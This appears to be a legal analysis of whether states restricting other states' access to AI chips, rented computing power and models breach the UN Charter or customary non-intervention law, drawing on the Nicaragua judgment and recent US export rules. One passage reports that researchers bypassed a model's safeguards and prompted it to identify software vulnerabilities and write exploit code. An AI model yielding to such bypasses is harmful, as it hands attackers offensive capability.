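# Restrictions on other states' access to AI infrastructure under the UN Charter

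## The Charter rules and the terms of the dispute

Since 19 November 2026, a United States rule has required a licence to ship or transfer advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if a data centre will use them to supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The US export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it wanted to stop companies from getting round existing controls by renting chips in third countries.

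An access restriction is a measure by which one state prevents another state, or the people and firms in it, from obtaining AI infrastructure, or limits what they can obtain. The dispute is over whether the restricting state breaches the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty to which almost every state belongs, or the customary law tied to it. Governments that object call such measures coercion and a denial of their equality, while those that impose them regard the choice of whom to supply as their own.

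AI infrastructure here means the chips, data centres, cloud services and trained models that people need to build or use AI. The chips perform the calculations, and *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a trade-law bulletin, describes large clusters of them as necessary for training the most advanced models. Developers can rent time on chips from cloud companies over the internet instead of owning them, so the user, the data centre and the chip's designer may be in three different countries. Training produces model weights, the long lists of numbers that determine how a model responds, and anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. The November rule tightened control over rented computing power but removed an earlier US control on weights, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote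 Access* (2026).

### What the Charter requires, and of whom

Six provisions of the United Nations Charter come up in arguments about access restrictions. They are addressed to different parties, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from citing an article against a party it does not bind.

| Article | What it provides | Whom it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2(1) | The UN rests on "the sovereign equality of all its Members" | The UN and, through the opening words of Article 2, its members |
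| 2(4) | No "threat or use of force" against another state's "territorial integrity or political independence", or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes | Every member state |
| 2(7) | No authority for the UN to intervene in "matters which are essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", apart from enforcement measures under Chapter VII | The UN |
| 41 | Power to order measures short of armed force, including "complete or partial interruption of economic relations" | The Security Council, whose decisions members must then carry out under Article 25 |
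| 51 | An "inherent right of individual or collective self-defence if an armed attack occurs" | Member states, which must report what they do to the Council |
| 53 | No "enforcement action" by regional bodies unless the Council authorises it | Regional organisations and states that act through them |

Of the six, only Article 2(4) prohibits a specific act by a state acting alone against another state, which is the use of force. Article 41 allows the Council to interrupt economic relations, but it does not expressly prohibit individual states from doing so.

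Article 2(7) limits what the UN may do, so it does not apply to a national licensing rule. A government that has lost access to chips may still cite it first, because it concerns intervention in domestic affairs. If anything, a restricting state could cite it in its own defence, by arguing that its export licences are a domestic matter in which the UN has no authority to intervene.

The duty of states not to intervene in each other's affairs is "part and parcel of customary international law", according to the leading authority, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a judgment of the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court. Nicaragua had sued the United States over, among other things, its support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan ports. The Court accepted that the principle is "not, as such, spelt out" in the Charter, but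 reasoned that the Charter was never meant to write down every essential principle of the law in force. It also noted that states had presented the duty as a corollary of sovereign equality, since no state has authority to run the affairs of its legal equals.

The judges had a procedural reason to rely so heavily on customary law. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction with a reservation about disputes under multilateral treaties, so the Court could not rule on breaches of the Charter as such. The judges held that a customary rule exists separately even where a treaty contains an identical one. A state that cannot bring a claim under the Charter may therefore still have one under customary law, if a court has jurisdiction over the dispute.

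### How custom forms, and what a resolution adds

Customary international law is unwritten law that binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as law. The International Law Commission, a body of jurists whom the General Assembly elects to help codify international law, set out the method for identifying such rules in the United Nations' *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018). Anyone who asserts a customary rule must separately show a general practice and *opinio juris*, the belief of states that the law requires or allows what they are doing. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Both elements are necessary because states may follow a practice merely as usage, and the Commission describes belief without practice as "mere aspiration".

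The test is hard to meet for AI. If most chip-producing states sold freely to everyone for twenty years because the sales were profitable, their uniform conduct would not prove a duty to sell, since commercial interest would explain it just as well. The Commission gives more weight to practice that burdens a state or runs against its clear interests, because a sense of obligation is then the likelier explanation. Speeches by governments that want chips but have none to sell may express a legal belief, but they do not meet the test without matching conduct from the states that could supply chips.

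State practice does not have to be perfect, however. The International Court of Justice thought it enough that states generally comply and that other states treat departures as breaches. A state that appears to break a rule but defends itself by citing an exception within the rule confirms the rule. By that reasoning, a government that answers criticism of an embargo with "this is not coercion" does more to support the ban on coercion than to weaken it. Governments would weaken the ban if they began to assert a legal right to coerce and others accepted the claim.

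A state can also stay outside a customary rule by objecting while the rule is still forming. It must object clearly, tell other states and keep objecting. The UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) sets out these conditions in its annex, which contains the Commission's conclusions. Once the rule exists, a new objection comes too late. If a duty to share computing power began to emerge, the main chip-producing states could object from the start, and if enough other states joined them, no general rule would form.

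Under Articles 10 to 14 of the Charter, the General Assembly can discuss and recommend but not legislate for member states, so a vote there to condemn an access restriction does not make the restriction unlawful. According to the International Law Commission's conclusions, a resolution "cannot, of itself, create" a customary rule. It can, however, provide evidence of one. Nearly every state sits in the Assembly, so members' support for a text that purports to declare existing law may show what they believe the law to be.

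According to the Commission's commentary, how much a resolution shows depends on its wording, the negotiations, the explanations that governments gave for their votes, and the size of the majority. Negative votes and abstentions count against general acceptance, and a state may vote in favour for political reasons. Even unanimous support must be matched by state practice. A series of resolutions may record a legal belief as it develops, but repetition does not make up for a lack of practice.

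### The 1970 Friendly Relations Declaration

The *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), General Assembly Resolution 2625, is the resolution lawyers cite most often in this field. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 24 October 1970. Its text, printed in the UN General Assembly's *Resolutions Adopted on the Reports of the Sixth Committee* (1970), elaborates seven principles: the ban on force, peaceful settlement of disputes, non-intervention, co-operation, equal rights and self-determination of peoples, sovereign equality, and good faith in meeting obligations. The section on non-intervention takes the phrase "domestic jurisdiction" from Article 2(7) but applies it to states, which may be one reason people often mistake that article for the source of states' duty not to intervene.

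Courts treat parts of the Declaration as evidence of custom largely because of how states behaved when they adopted it. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice compared it with resolution 2131, an earlier General Assembly declaration on non-intervention. The United States had voted for resolution 2131 while calling it "only a statement of political intention and not a formulation of law". Five years later, the 1970 Declaration repeated the essentials of that resolution and described its own contents as basic principles of international law, and the American representative made no such statement. The Court took consent to such a text as acceptance of its rules, though it added that one must draw such conclusions "with all due caution". It also found that states had often intervened abroad in support of rebels but had not claimed a new legal right to do so.

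How far this reasoning extends is debatable. In a United Nations record of the International Law Commission's 2018 debates, one speaker thought that the Court had treated the Declaration as customary law outright in the Nicaragua case and in a later case about the Congo. The Commission's final conclusions are more cautious and require each provision to correspond to a general practice accepted as law. The cautious reading seems safer because the Declaration's language varies in strength. It sets out a "duty" not to intervene and a general duty to co-operate, but uses only "should" for co-operation in science and technology.

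The provision most relevant to access restrictions is a sentence against using economic measures to coerce another state. Its standing is less secure than that of the passages on armed intervention, because the judges in the Nicaragua case defined only the aspects of non-intervention they needed for a case mainly about armed activity. In *Intervention's Idiosyncrasies*, Stephen Townley (2019) describes a long-running split between states and scholars who think the line between lawful pressure and unlawful intervention is clear and others, including the British and American governments, who have found the concept too imprecise to apply with confidence. Townley, a former deputy legal adviser at the US mission to the UN, also finds the rule hard to apply, but he argues that lawyers should apply it as a flexible standard, weighing the circumstances of each case.

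### Unfriendly, wrongful and excused acts

A state incurs legal responsibility only by breaking a rule that binds it. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) define an internationally wrongful act as an action or omission that is attributable to a state and breaches one of its international obligations. For example, state A might promise by treaty to let state B buy 10,000 AI chips a year, then order its customs officers to hold the shipments. This would be a wrongful act, because the officers act for A and the order breaches a treaty that binds A.

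If there were no treaty and no other rule required A to let the chips go, the same order to the customs officers would be an act of retorsion, which the International Law Commission (2001) defined as "unfriendly" conduct that is consistent with all of the acting state's obligations. The Commission's examples include embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid. A would need no justification for retorsion and would not have to show that B did anything wrong first.

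In a third version, the treaty is back in force, but B has unlawfully seized a data centre belonging to A. If A withholds the chips until B returns the data centre or pays for it, A is breaking its promise to make B comply with the law. This is a countermeasure, an otherwise wrongful act that B's earlier breach excuses if A also meets further conditions, such as proportionality.

The stopped shipment is the same in all three versions, and only the obligations that apply to it differ. Any legal assessment of an access restriction therefore has to begin by asking which obligation, if any, the restriction breaches. That obligation might come from a Charter article, the customary duty of non-intervention, or a trade agreement between the two states. If the restriction breaches none, it is lawful as between them, and the restricting state does not need to prove a special right to refuse. A hostile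 motive alone does not change this. The Commission classed unfriendly acts as retorsion "whatever their motivation", so long as they are compatible with the acting state's obligations to the target. Purpose becomes relevant when the obligation refers to it, as the ban on coercion arguably does.

Whether a restriction is unfair is therefore a separate question from whether it is unlawful. In the commentary to the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with comments*, the Commission wrote that responsibility "results exclusively from a wrongful act contrary to international law". A restriction could leave a poor country's hospitals and universities without computing power, serve mainly to protect a rival's commercial lead, and still break no rule. A government might also breach a supply treaty by stopping a shipment for a reason most people would applaud,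 such as keeping chips out of a weapons programme, if the treaty contains no exception for that purpose.

The target state's options depend on whether the restriction is unlawful or merely unfair. If it is unlawful, the target can demand that the restricting state stop and make reparation, and may eventually take countermeasures. If it is only unfair, the target can protest, seek votes in the Assembly, find other suppliers or respond with retorsion, such as refusing to export minerals it has never promised to sell. A target that suspends its own treaty obligations in response to an embargo that turns out to have been lawful has no earlier breach to justify doing so. The International Law Commission warned that a state taking countermeasures on its own reading of the law "acts at its peril" and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act.

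## How access to chips, computing power and models is restricted

Access restrictions differ in how far they reach beyond the restricting state's own territory. A customs officer who holds a crate of chips at an American port is acting at home, whereas an American order about which customers a data centre in Norway may serve takes effect mostly in Norway. From the shortest reach to the longest, the measures are:

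| Measure | What the restricting state controls | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to export | Goods that leave its own territory | US controls on chip sales to China, October 2022 |
| Quotas and conditional licences | How much a foreign buyer gets, and on what terms | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025; H200 rule, January 2026 |
| Control of goods made abroad | Foreign products that depend on its technology | US rules on foreign-made chips and equipment, December 2024 |
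| Control of remote access | Whom a foreign data centre may serve | US rule of 19 November 2026 |
| Withdrawal of a model | Whether people abroad may use a model over the internet | US directive of 12 June 2026 |
| Remote disabling | Equipment or software that a foreign user already has | A command that stops chips after their sale (hypothetical) |
| Physical prevention | The hardware itself | Stopping a ship that carries chips (hypothetical) |

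A restriction also looks less coercive if the government's declared purpose is to keep chips out of weapons programmes than if it is to make another government change its policy.

### Refusing to export

The current US controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that sending advanced AI chips, or equipment for making them, to China would require a licence, which it would normally refuse. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling China versions with slower connections between chips, which kept them just below the limits.

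The agency closed that gap a year later with rules that took effect on 17 November 2023. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, the agency said it aimed to restrict China's ability to buy or manufacture high-end chips "critical for military advantage". By including manufacture, the United States tried to slow China's development of substitutes as well as withhold its own products.

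Official statements about these controls focus on military use. Morrison Foerster describes a broader aim, which is to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies for building the most capable AI models, whether military or civilian. The two aims are hard to separate in practice, because the same chips can train a model for a hospital or an army.

### Quotas and conditional licences

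On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the agency published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have rationed advanced chips across the world. It sorted countries into three tiers. Buyers in 18 favoured allies, among them Japan, Britain and Germany, would have faced few limits, while China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo would have remained almost entirely shut out. Most other countries, including some EU members such as Poland, fell into a middle tier with a cap of about 50,000 H100-equivalent chips each. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that serves as a common unit of comparison.)

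A government in the middle tier could double its country's chip cap by aligning its own export controls with the American ones. This offer made access to more chips conditional on a change in another state's trade policy, which a plain refusal to sell does not do.

According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule also required licences worldwide for the weights of certain advanced "closed" models, meaning those whose developers have not published the weights. In the rule's abstract, the Bureau of Industry and Security called the controls necessary to protect national security and foreign policy interests. The trade-law bulletin *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* says the rule aimed both to keep advanced AI from malicious actors and to ensure access for countries and companies that accepted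 certain safety and security conditions.

Most of the AI Diffusion Rule's obligations were due to start on 15 May 2025. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. The rule remained formally in place until the November 2026 rule repealed it. It is therefore weak evidence of state practice, but it shows how far an American government was prepared to go in ranking other states.

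The next major change loosened the controls. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that companies could sell China the Nvidia H200, a more capable successor to the H100, and a comparable AMD chip in exchange for a 25 per cent fee to the US government. The rule implementing this took effect on 15 January 2026. The agency had previously presumed that it would refuse a licence, but under the new rule it would consider each application for chips up to that level on its merits.

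The conditions, printed in the Federal Register (2026), are strict:

- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 400,000 units, China and Macau together can receive at most 200,000.
- The exporter must certify that the sales will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
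- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the applicant must list any remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran.

The looser policy covers only exports from the United States. The agency still presumes refusal for shipments from other countries to China and for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

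The declared aim differs from the one given in 2023. The agency cited a need to "maintain the United States' technological superiority" and said the conditions should keep the destination country's advanced computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A setback to purely civilian AI in China would also serve this relative goal. The fee also weakens the security argument, since a government that takes a share of the proceeds evidently considers the sale tolerable. But the H200 was by then a generation behind Nvidia's best chips, so allowing its sale while withholding newer chips is at least consistent.

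The November 2026 rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the requirements to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that buyers there might pass the chips on to users the United States wants to exclude. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

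Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need the new licence if the exporter files reports. A Brazilian cloud company in São Paulo would therefore need a licence to import chips that an American competitor in the same city could import without one. The agency does not accuse any of the five governments of threatening the United States. The policy is aimed mainly at China, but it also restricts companies from these third states.

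### Chips and equipment made abroad

Many advanced AI chips are designed by American companies but made abroad, usually in Taiwan, by foundries, which are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. These chips can reach a buyer without entering the United States. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States still requires licences for such chips if they were made using certain American technology. Other states contest its authority to do this.

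In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended this method to more chipmaking equipment and added controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need to work at full speed. The stated aim was to "impair the capability to produce" the most advanced chips in certain countries and by certain companies. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) notes that this was one of a series of rules issued before and after the change of president. Both administrations have used the method. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps control over foreign-made AI chips in force for every destination.

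That rule also puts more of the burden on foreign factories. A foundry or chip-packaging company that handles an advanced chip must presume that it is a controlled data-centre chip unless the evidence shows otherwise. If the United States has not approved the chip's designer, the new rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, and these depend on where the designer or its parent company is based. The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to oversee companies from certain countries that use factories in third countries to make advanced chips. A foundry in Taiwan may therefore have to refuse a foreign designer's order because of an American presumption about what the chip is for.

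### Computing power rented from foreign data centres

The November 2026 rule restricts the renting of chips abroad by requiring a licence to export, re-export or transfer chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of compute to companies the rule targets. These include companies from Macau. The rule classifies a company by where it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Oslo counts as Chinese.

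Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Developers train the most capable models on tens of thousands of such chips, so the rule starts to apply far below that scale. The total also includes chips in "linked" data centres that share work across a network, so an operator cannot escape the rule just by dividing its chips among several buildings.

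A data centre can also come under the rule if its use changes. Suppose a Norwegian data centre buys 2,000 H100s to serve Norwegian banks, then rents 1,000 of them to the Chinese firm's subsidiary. The data centre now needs an American licence, although the chips have not moved and the original sale was proper. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future export restrictions.

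The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the rule on security grounds, listing uses that could threaten the United States: the development of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation. The details of the rule partly support this rationale. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, because the agency does not think they pose the same threat. A rule meant simply to damage Chinese internet companies would be unlikely to exempt these systems.

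John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, described the aim more broadly. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the rule would also "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The committee did not write the rule, so his words are weaker evidence of the rule's purpose than the agency's own, but they resemble what the agency wrote in January about technological superiority.

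The November rule is also aimed at third states. The agency says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. This threat is directed at governments as well as companies, because it is meant to make governments police their own data centres in line with American policy. Of the rule's declared aims, this one comes closest to an attempt to influence another state's choices.

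The Bureau of Industry and Security announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it, which suggests that it reflects White House policy rather than the bureau's own initiative. The interim rule is in force while the bureau takes public comments until January 2027, and its details may still change. *New BIS rule targets AI chips flowing to China through third countries* (Gonzalez, 2026) still described it as the new measure on 3 December 2026, and no later US chip control appears to have replaced it.

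### Withdrawing a model

In June 2026 the United States applied export controls to the use of AI models over the internet. The US company Anthropic had released two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

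On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It took effect immediately, and because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it shut off both models for everyone.

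Lutnick's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through diversion, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters report in iTnews. The immediate cause was a finding by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability.

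It is disputed whether the directive served its declared aim. Anthropic tested other models and found that several could identify the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 denied Chinese intelligence little that it could not get elsewhere, at least for this technique. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. However, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis for the government's concern in the models' publicly reported offensive capabilities.

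The directive's scope is harder to explain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited deals with military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, yet he restricted access for all foreign nationals, whatever their country or occupation. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide requirement on those grounds "without precedent".

The directive was an "is informed" letter, by which the agency notifies a single company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Egan, 2026) notes that the government had used such letters before for chip exports to China. Treating remote use of a model as an export was new. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code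 changes hands. A customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Whether it did is a question of American law, and a ruling against the directive would not establish a breach of the Charter.

The government eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the requirement still applied to all other organisations and that the controls on Fable 5 remained. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day. By then only a set of US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still working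 with the government to extend access to other partners in the US and abroad.

The United States attached conditions when it lifted the controls. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company did not keep its commitments. Access for foreign governments that rely on such models now depends partly on an arrangement to which they are not a party.

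The US government has also limited access without a formal order. OpenAI, another leading US developer, at first released its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at the government's request. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases. By October the administration had a framework for AI models but had not published it. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

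A company's own decision to withhold a model is not attributable to a state. When a company acts on an informal government request that it could in theory refuse, attribution is much less certain than it was for the directive of 12 June.

### Disabling equipment and physical prevention

Although some European lawmakers called the power Washington showed in June a "kill switch", Anthropic only stopped providing a service, and its customers' own computers and data centres kept working. Remote disabling would go further and stop chips or software that a foreign user already possesses. Physical prevention would go further still, for example by intercepting a shipment at sea or damaging a data centre. The US chip rules from 2022 to 2026 and the June directive rely on licences and on penalties for companies that act without one. They order neither remote disabling nor physical prevention.

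### Allied controls and Pax Silica

The United States could not have kept chipmaking equipment from China on its own, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the essential machines. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023. The Netherlands followed in September with licences for certain advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch government had already kept the most advanced machines made by ASML, the country's leading manufacturer, out of China. Both governments controlled exports from their own territory, which is the type of restriction with the shortest reach, and neither named China in its rules.

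Japan said it wanted to prevent military use of its technology. The Dutch government told its parliament it had three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependence on others, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. The third is close to the American aim of January 2026, so the United States is not the only state that wants to stay ahead.

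Allies can avoid American licensing of their manufacturers' exports by adopting similar restrictions themselves. When the United States extended its authority over foreign-made chip equipment in December 2024, it exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, among other countries. This incentive makes it difficult to tell how far an ally's controls are a free choice.

Pax Silica is a looser arrangement, which the United States launched on 12 December 2025 with partners including Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia and Israel. Its declaration is a political statement about the security of AI supply chains, from minerals to chips and data centres, and sets no quotas or licence requirements. Its declared aims are to reduce dependence on suppliers who could use that dependence to coerce others, and to protect sensitive technology from countries of concern. Taking part does not guarantee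 access to American chips. Singapore attended the launch summit, and eleven months later the United States introduced new licence requirements for five countries, including Singapore.

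## When withholding AI infrastructure becomes unlawful intervention

A refusal to sell chips breaks customary international law if it amounts to intervention in another state's affairs. Under the test the International Court of Justice set out in the Nicaragua case, the target state must show that the restriction bears on a matter the state may decide freely and that it involves coercion. The judges called coercion the "very essence" of prohibited intervention but never defined it, and most of the disagreement about access restrictions is about what counts as coercion.

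### Matters the target may decide freely

The reserved domain covers matters that international law leaves a state free to decide. The Court's examples were a state's political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Taxing online advertising or funding a national AI model would normally fall within it. Most military uses of AI would too, since the Court observed in the same judgment that only rules a state has accepted limit its armaments.

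Treaties and binding Security Council decisions narrow each state's reserved domain to a different extent. Helal (2019), in *On Coercion in International Law*, gives the example of North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty but remains under Security Council orders to dismantle its nuclear programme. Because of those orders, a demand that it disarm does not intrude on its reserved domain. By the same reasoning, a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could not complain of intervention if a supplier withheld computing power until it stopped using AI to design nerve agents for its army.

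The rule against intervention protects states, not companies. If the United States stops a Chinese firm from renting chips in Oslo, it is not intervening in China's affairs unless it is using the firm to put pressure on the Chinese government.

The target also has a better case if the choice it claims to have lost belongs to it alone, such as whether to keep a tax law that the restricting state wants repealed. Obtaining American chips is not such a choice, because a sale needs a willing seller and the supplier's government decides its own trade policy.

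### What the 1970 Declaration forbids

Coercion can be economic or political as well as military. The Friendly Relations Declaration bars every state from using or encouraging economic, political or other measures "to coerce another State" if the aim is "the subordination of the exercise of its sovereign rights" and "advantages of any kind".

These words require a purpose as well as a method, so even a very damaging embargo would fall outside them if it were not an attempt to make the target give up a sovereign right. "Advantages of any kind" is broad enough to cover a tax repeal or a mining concession. But the drafters left "coerce" undefined, so a government that cuts off chips can accept the sentence and still deny coercing anyone.

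The Charter of the Organization of American States, to which the United States and Brazil are both parties, contains a similar rule. It forbids coercive economic measures meant to force another state's sovereign will and obtain advantages from it. Brazil could cite this ban against the chip licences that the United States introduced in November 2026, but it would have to prove that they had the forbidden purpose. The declared reason for the licences, the risk that buyers in Brazil might pass chips on, does not establish that purpose.

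### The economic measures against Nicaragua

The Nicaragua case is also the main authority on economic pressure, because the International Court of Justice ruled on a trade embargo and cuts to aid and sugar imports, as well as on mines and support for rebels. Between July 1979 and January 1981, the United States gave Nicaragua's new Sandinista government more than $100 million in economic aid. Congress had made the aid conditional on the president certifying that Nicaragua was not supporting violence or terrorism in other countries. The White House certified this in September 1980 but suspended the aid in January 1981. It ended the aid that April, when it decided that it could no longer make that certification. Nicaragua's finance minister put the loss at more than $36 million a year.

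In September 1983 President Reagan cut Nicaragua's quota for sugar exports to the United States by 90 per cent. The minister estimated the loss at $15 million to $18 million, since Nicaraguan sugar sold at preferential prices on the American market. On 1 May 1985 Reagan declared a national emergency and banned all trade with Nicaragua and visits by its ships and aircraft. Nicaragua also complained that the United States had blocked loans to it from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank.

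Nicaragua's lawyers admitted that some of these steps were lawful in themselves but argued that together they systematically violated the duty of non-intervention. The Court rejected this argument in one sentence, holding that the economic measures did not breach the customary duty. It heard no American defence of the measures because the United States had withdrawn from the case in January 1985.

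The judges did not explain why they treated the economic measures differently from American support for the contras, although the same government was responsible for both in the same years. A few paragraphs earlier, they had found that the United States intended to coerce Nicaragua on matters it was entitled to decide freely by funding, training and arming the contras, and they had called this "a clear breach" of non-intervention. They may have had in mind the open disagreement among states about economic coercion, but the judgment does not mention it at this point.

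A later passage is more useful to a state that wants to stop selling chips. The Court wrote that a state need not keep up a trading relationship "longer than it sees fit", unless a treaty or another specific legal obligation requires it to. However, this sentence comes from the judgment's discussion of a treaty, not of intervention. It establishes that states are generally free to stop trading, but does not settle whether they may use that freedom as leverage for a political demand.

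The United States did have a treaty commitment in this case, under the Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation it had signed with Nicaragua in 1956. The Court found that ending all commerce so abruptly defeated the treaty's purpose and breached an article that guaranteed freedom of commerce and allowed Nicaraguan ships into American ports. On the day it announced the embargo, the United States gave notice to end the treaty, but the treaty required a year's notice.

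The judges also found that the other economic measures did not violate the treaty. They thought the sugar cut did not go far enough to defeat the treaty's purpose. They described aid as more "unilateral and voluntary" than trade, so ending it could violate the treaty only in exceptional circumstances. The opposition to bank loans had too little to do with the treaty. The judges also rejected Nicaragua's argument that a treaty of friendship obliges each party to avoid all unfriendly acts.

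The treaty contained an exception for measures "necessary to protect" a party's essential security interests. The judges held that they could decide whether the embargo was necessary, because the exception did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". They found that the exception did not justify the embargo, because they saw no evidence of how Nicaragua's policies, which the United States had already been criticising for four years, had become a threat by May 1985.

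Under the judgment, the legality of an AI restriction depends heavily on what the restricting state has promised. Free computing time for a foreign university resembles the aid, and a government could normally withdraw it at will. A reduced chip quota resembles the sugar cut. A sudden halt to all trade in AI hardware, despite a treaty guaranteeing freedom of commerce, would be much harder to defend, though still narrower than the 1985 embargo.

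### Extortion and control

Legal scholars have since tried to supply the definition that the judges left out. One approach separates two models of coercion, extortion and control.

Under the extortion model, the restricting state makes a demand about something in the target's reserved domain and threatens harm if the target refuses. The harm can be unrelated to the demand, as when a government withholds chips to change another country's fishing policy. A demand without a threat is only diplomacy, but a threat is enough even if the restricting state was bluffing or never carries it out. The target also doesn't have to give in for the model to apply. Caroline Krass, as general counsel of the US Department of Defense, argued that a rule requiring success would disadvantage states that are better able to withstand coercion and reward states whose attempts at coercion fail.

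Under the control model, the restricting state directly takes a decision away from the target, without making a demand. If state A hacks state B's election computers and changes the result, it has coerced B even though B's leaders know nothing about it. This model explains why funding rebels counts as intervention even without an ultimatum. It also has some support from governments. Australia, New Zealand and Britain have all described coercion in terms of depriving a state of control, and New Zealand adds that the deprivation must be intentional.

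Both models need a threshold, or every trade dispute would be unlawful. Scholars have proposed three for the extortion model: a short list of acts that states agree are coercive, any harm that violates the target's legal rights, or any sufficiently severe harm, lawful or not. Those who favour the severity threshold draw an analogy with blackmail. It is lawful to tell a woman that her husband is having an affair, and lawful to ask him for money, but in many countries it is a crime to demand money from him for keeping quiet. A lawful refusal to sell could likewise become unlawful when a state ties it to a demand.

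Helal, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues that restrictions are coercive only if the restricting state uses at least one unlawful means. He considers embargoes and export controls generally lawful unless a specific rule forbids them, such as one in a trade agreement or human rights law. He rejects severity as the test because states act from many motives, so nobody can reliably show that pressure caused a change of policy. He adds that a test based on impact could excuse a blatant ultimatum if the target stood firm.

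Helal's theory is less favourable to states that restrict access than that suggests, because he treats intervention as a "composite breach", made up of separate acts that serve a single purpose. Lawful measures become part of the breach when a state combines them with unlawful ones to force a decision within the target's reserved domain. Helal therefore criticises the judges in the Nicaragua case for assessing each American measure separately. He argues that they should have assessed the trade embargo and the cut in the sugar quota together with the mining of Nicaragua's harbours and the support for the contras, as parts of one campaign.

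His test is easier to apply than a severity test because a court can check a measure against a treaty more easily than it can assess how much pressure the measure exerts. But under his test, a measure counts as intervention only if the restricting state has also broken some other rule. A powerful state could therefore put any amount of pressure on a small one, provided it used only lawful refusals.

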